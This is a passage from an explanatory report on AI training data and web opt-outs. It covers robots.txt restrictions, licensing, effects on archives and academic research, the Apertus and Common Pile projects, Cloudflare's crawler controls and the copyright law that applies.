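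This is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining has stopped producing better models. It is weaker evidence about the text that publishers have closed to crawlers, because the test used OpenAI's own code. A model could get much better at predicting code without learning anything new about medicine or current events.

Fast progress in AI doesn't show that web text is plentiful, because models can improve while the supply stays flat or shrinks. A better algorithm can get more out of the same text, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Models might have improved faster with more text, but the published record isn't enough to tell.

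Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which allows a rough estimate of how much text they needed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and computing power is used most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^26 operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Developers often use far more text per parameter, but even at ten times the ratio the total would be about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock. These figures suggest that most of these models used much less than the full stock, but they don't refute the forecast of Villalobos and colleagues, which allows until 2032.

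Some recent progress also comes from training that needs little new web text. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the gains depend on which tasks developers choose to train on, and more web pages would not replace that training.

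In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which are a form of synthetic data, meaning training material that models generate. Developers can also have a model rewrite existing pages or produce worked solutions to problems. Villalobos and colleagues had already named synthetic data as a possible way past the data wall, along with learning from other kinds of data and using text more efficiently. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. It is a poor substitute for reporting or medical research, because a model can't generate a true account of an event or a clinical trial it has no information about.

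Licences fill more of that gap. A developer that pays a publisher can use text that robots.txt closes to everyone else, and sometimes paywalled archives that crawlers never reached. But licensed publishers add little text. Ten of the opted-out news sites that lost the most documents in Fan and colleagues' filtering, among them the BBC, the New York Times and the Washington Post, together supplied about one billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, roughly 0.02% of the dataset. FineWeb-Edu leaves out much of the news, but even many times that amount would barely change when text runs out. Developers who buy licences are paying mainly for accuracy, freshness and legal safety. Those who can't afford them have to do without the text or rely on old and republished copies.

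## What do the restrictions mean for open research and archives?

Universities and non-profit archives can rarely afford licences. Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of the conflict between publishers and AI companies, because website owners have no precise way to block the companies while admitting everyone else. A robots.txt file can bar particular crawlers but not particular uses of the data. A newspaper that objects only to commercial training therefore has to bar Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as well as the companies' own crawlers, or the companies could take its articles from Common Crawl. Some owners bar every crawler instead of listing individual ones, which also shuts out those run by universities.

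The restrictions affect more than AI research. Longpre and colleagues cite a report that more than 10,000 research articles in various fields refer to Common Crawl. Their audit could trace past restrictions only because the Internet Archive had kept old copies of the sites.

### How often archives are blocked

In the 2024 audit, 83.4% of the robots.txt files that barred at least one other tracked organisation also barred Common Crawl, the same rate as for Anthropic. The rate was 32.3% for the Internet Archive and 17.1% for Google's search crawler. Many site owners apparently regarded Common Crawl as part of the AI industry but distinguished it from the Internet Archive, which people visit to read old pages. By May 2025, almost as many reputable news sites barred Common Crawl's CCBot as barred OpenAI's GPTBot.

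The Internet Archive has since lost access to some large sites, while companies that pay for the content have kept theirs. In August 2025 Reddit announced that it would stop the archive from saving anything except Reddit's homepage, because AI companies had been copying Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI. The New York Times, which licenses articles to Amazon, was also blocking the archive's crawlers by early 2026.

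The inequality is smaller for older text because Common Crawl's past batches remain free, so a university can train on an article from 2019 as easily as a company can. Universities lack new text, and this loss is worse for people who study the web itself, since nobody can later archive a page that has changed or disappeared. A model can often learn the same fact from another source, but a historian has no substitute for a record of what a particular site published on a particular day.

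Publishing training data also exposes open projects to copyright complaints, which are harder to bring against a company that keeps its dataset secret. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that unlicensed text makes it hard for researchers to share their training data, and that such complaints have already forced an earlier open dataset, the Pile, offline.

### Why publishers block them anyway

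In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the long-term development of the internet's technical standards, brought together publishers, AI companies, archives and researchers to discuss opt-outs. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), published as RFC 9969, summarises the discussion. Several participants described search as a fair exchange, in which a site lets a search engine copy its pages and receives visitors in return. They saw no such exchange in AI training, and some considered AI hostile to publishers because it can draw visitors away from their sites.

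The sites with the most to lose also restrict crawlers most. In the 2024 audit, 53.2% of the 2,000 largest domains had advertisements and 24.6% had a paywall, compared with 5.4% and 1.6% of the random sample. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying writers for past use of their text in training, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

Publishers also have good reason to see archives as a route to commercial training. An archive that gives its pages to everyone can't guarantee that only researchers will use them, and Longpre and colleagues report that datasets made from Common Crawl are the main component of most modern language models. Free copies also weaken a publisher's position when it tries to sell a licence.

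The workshop's participants quickly agreed that the present system serves neither side, and one said that "no one is better off". A representative of an AI company said that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opt out. If so, blocking an archive puts more pressure on the researchers who depend on it than on large companies, at least where the companies want quantity. A publisher with exclusive reporting or specialist knowledge has more leverage.

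### Apertus: current refusals, old crawls

Apertus is a family of open language models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers tried to build a large model that respects opt-outs, including those that sites posted after a crawler had copied their pages. The project's technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

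They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains. They then downloaded each site's January 2025 robots.txt and looked for rules aimed at AI crawlers. They went through all the crawls made between 2013 and 2024 and deleted any text those rules blocked. If a site had no robots.txt available, they kept its text.

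The filter removed about 4% of the multilingual text, compared with 8% of the English text. This may be because fewer of the multilingual sites restrict AI crawlers. A list of one million domains may also cover less of the text in a dataset with more than 1,800 languages.

Enough text remained to train two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each. The table compares the larger model, before it was trained to follow instructions, with three others. MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

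| Model | Training data public? | Average, general language tasks | MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

Apertus was competitive on general language tasks and outscored the other fully open models on the INCLUDE benchmark, but it did worse on factual knowledge than models of its size whose training data is undisclosed. After instruction training, it averaged 54.4 on coding and mathematics, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most competing models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which improves these skills, while Apertus had not yet been.

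These comparisons can't show how much respecting opt-outs reduces performance, because about 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English and the models differ in many other ways. In a controlled experiment, Fan and colleagues found little general loss in performance from the same kind of filtering, so the opt-outs probably explain only a small part of the gap.

The team also addressed the complaint that models reproduce their training text. It used a method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training calculation so that the model never learns complete passages. In the team's tests, this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times during training.

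In July 2026, the Apertus project released a version that also handles images and audio, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. The *Apertus* website still lists respect for opt-outs among the project's methods. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the model had four million downloads in its first year and has some practical uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its ability to compete.

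Apertus shows that a publicly funded team can honour robots.txt at large scale and still produce a usable model. But the team had to leave out all data from sites that barred AI crawlers, because its filter treated such a ban as a refusal of all AI training. Some of those publishers might have welcomed a Swiss university while refusing OpenAI, but they had no way to express this in robots.txt. The method also depends on an existing archive. The team filtered crawls that Common Crawl had made from 2013 to 2024, and sites that now bar CCBot will be missing from future crawls, even if their owners would allow universities to use them.

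### The Common Pile: only text with permission

Kandpal and colleagues, among them Longpre, took a stricter approach with the Common Pile than Apertus, which uses a page unless its site has objected. The Common Pile includes only text that is in the public domain or that its copyright holder has released for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. It holds about eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, American patents and court decisions, old books, Wikipedia, software code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

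Checking the permissions was much of the work. People often republish copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, which is known as licence laundering. The researchers therefore left out several large collections whose licence information they didn't trust. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl batches for Creative Commons licence marks, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those that had released all their content under these licences.

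In a controlled test, the researchers trained identical small models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from different datasets. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every benchmark. FineWeb, made from ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model did better on two tests of scientific and academic knowledge. It did much worse on tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest that the dataset lacks relevant text, and note that it contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports.

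They then trained Comma, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training length, such as Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the benchmarks and was especially good at code. A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 7B. Both comparisons are with models from 2023 and 2024. The newer Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

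The longer run used 2 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the first, drawn from the same mixture. The model therefore went through some sources as many as 16 times, and that much repetition can bring diminishing returns. Web text as a whole may last for years, but developers who accept only openly licensed text are already running short. The Common Pile also lacks most recent books and nearly all commercial journalism, and its text is mainly in English.

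An open licence can't admit researchers and exclude companies either, since it allows every use. Creative Commons offers a licence that forbids commercial use, but the Common Pile excludes text under it because the dataset is meant to be free for everyone. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose an open licence did not necessarily have language models in mind, so even they may not have knowingly agreed to AI training.

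### Signals that state a purpose

Longpre and colleagues propose a new protocol that lets website owners specify how others may use their pages instead of who may collect them. An owner could permit only search engines, only non-commercial AI, or only AI that credits its sources. A newspaper could also restrict its articles only while they are still news.

Cloudflare introduced a simple version, Content Signals, in September 2025. It adds a line to robots.txt:

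```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The last line lets every crawler collect every page. In the middle line, the owner accepts use in a search index and refuses use for training. A third signal, "ai-input", covers pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question. If the owner leaves a signal out, they neither grant nor refuse permission for that use. The default line that Lawenda found in Czech online shops also allows use in a search index but not for training.

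The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences in 2025 to define common terms. Its drafts from that year use a similar line, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", which a site can put in robots.txt or send with each page. RFC 9969, from May 2026, is a workshop report and does not make these terms a standard.

Signals of this kind would help archives more than university AI projects. Under the example file, Common Crawl could collect the site for linguists or historians, and a developer who later used the archive would have to leave the site out of training. Apertus has shown that developers can check such refusals long after the crawl. But "ai-train=no" makes no exception for universities, so it applies to a researcher who wants to train a model just as it applies to OpenAI.

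Nottingham and Krishnan explain a problem that the workshop's participants saw with adding a "non-commercial only" signal. A general-purpose model draws on all its training for every task, so it can't set aside certain documents when a commercial customer uses it. A company would have to leave the text out of the training data or train a separate model for each combination of conditions.

The objection is weaker for a university that trains one model purely for research, because the condition then applies to the whole model. It returns once the university publishes the model under a permissive licence, as the Apertus team did, because companies may then use it. The same applies to a public dataset. Open projects would have to choose between using non-commercial text and letting anyone use their work.

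Keeping a preference attached to a text is also difficult. Robots.txt covers a site, so the preference is lost when someone republishes an article elsewhere. Owners can embed a preference in some kinds of file, but software often strips it out, and plain text has no place to put it. A central register could recognise copies anywhere, but participants doubted that one could cover the whole internet. They also thought a complex set of terms was unlikely to succeed, which counts against the fine distinctions that Longpre and colleagues want.

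Crawler operators could also ignore a new signal. Participants complained most about having no way to check whether AI companies comply, but they broadly agreed to leave enforcement, audits and the identification of crawlers out of the first round of standards work. A publisher that distrusts AI companies therefore has little reason to reopen its site to an archive and rely on the signal to keep those companies from using its content.

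### Cloudflare's blocks

Cloudflare can enforce its customers' refusal of crawlers because it delivers their pages and can withhold them. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default, though site owners could still admit particular ones. GuruFocus' *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots by Default* describes it as the first major internet infrastructure company to require permission or payment, with payment made through a trial scheme called pay per crawl.

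A year later, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate controls for search, training and "agent" crawlers in place of this single setting. They are available to all customers, including those on free plans. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, the defaults for new domains from 15 September 2026 allow search crawlers and block training and agent crawlers on pages with advertisements. A crawler used for both search and training is blocked wherever training crawlers are blocked. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that existing free accounts would move to these defaults unless they opted out.

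*Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Cloudflare feature that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match the owner's settings. This should reduce contradictions between what the file permits and what the server does.

Cloudflare's new defaults apply to pages with advertisements, which reflects publishers' concern about losing visitors and could cover a lot of text. In the 2024 audit, sites with advertisements supplied roughly 24% of C4's tokens, 35% of Dolma's and 45% of RefinedWeb's, though with wide margins of error. But only some of those sites use Cloudflare, and the defaults apply to new domains and free accounts, which probably include few of the large publishers.

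An owner who uses these controls could admit a university's crawler by name while blocking the companies' crawlers and enforcing the block. But each research group would have to persuade each owner separately, and the default makes no exception for academic training. Archives fit the three categories poorly because people use their copies for search, training and study. If an owner's settings block an archive as a training crawler, historians as well as AI companies lose access to the copies it would have made.

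### Where the law makes the distinction

European law distinguishes researchers from companies. The machine-readable opt-out, or reservation, comes from Article 4(3) of the EU's Copyright Directive. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The act exempts open-source models from some other duties but not this one.

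Under a separate rule in Article 3 of the directive, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, may mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access. Rights holders can't opt out of this rule. A reservation in robots.txt can therefore bind a company but not a university copying the same page for research.

The exception doesn't require a website to deliver the page, so a paywall or a block in Cloudflare's network can still keep the university out. It covers copying for research but doesn't settle whether the university may publish the resulting dataset or model for companies to use.

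The United States has no equivalent exception for research. Judge Stein's reasoning that robots.txt amounts to a request applies to universities as well as companies. A university that copies pages without permission would rely mainly on fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts decide fair use case by case, and a non-profit educational purpose is one factor in the user's favour.
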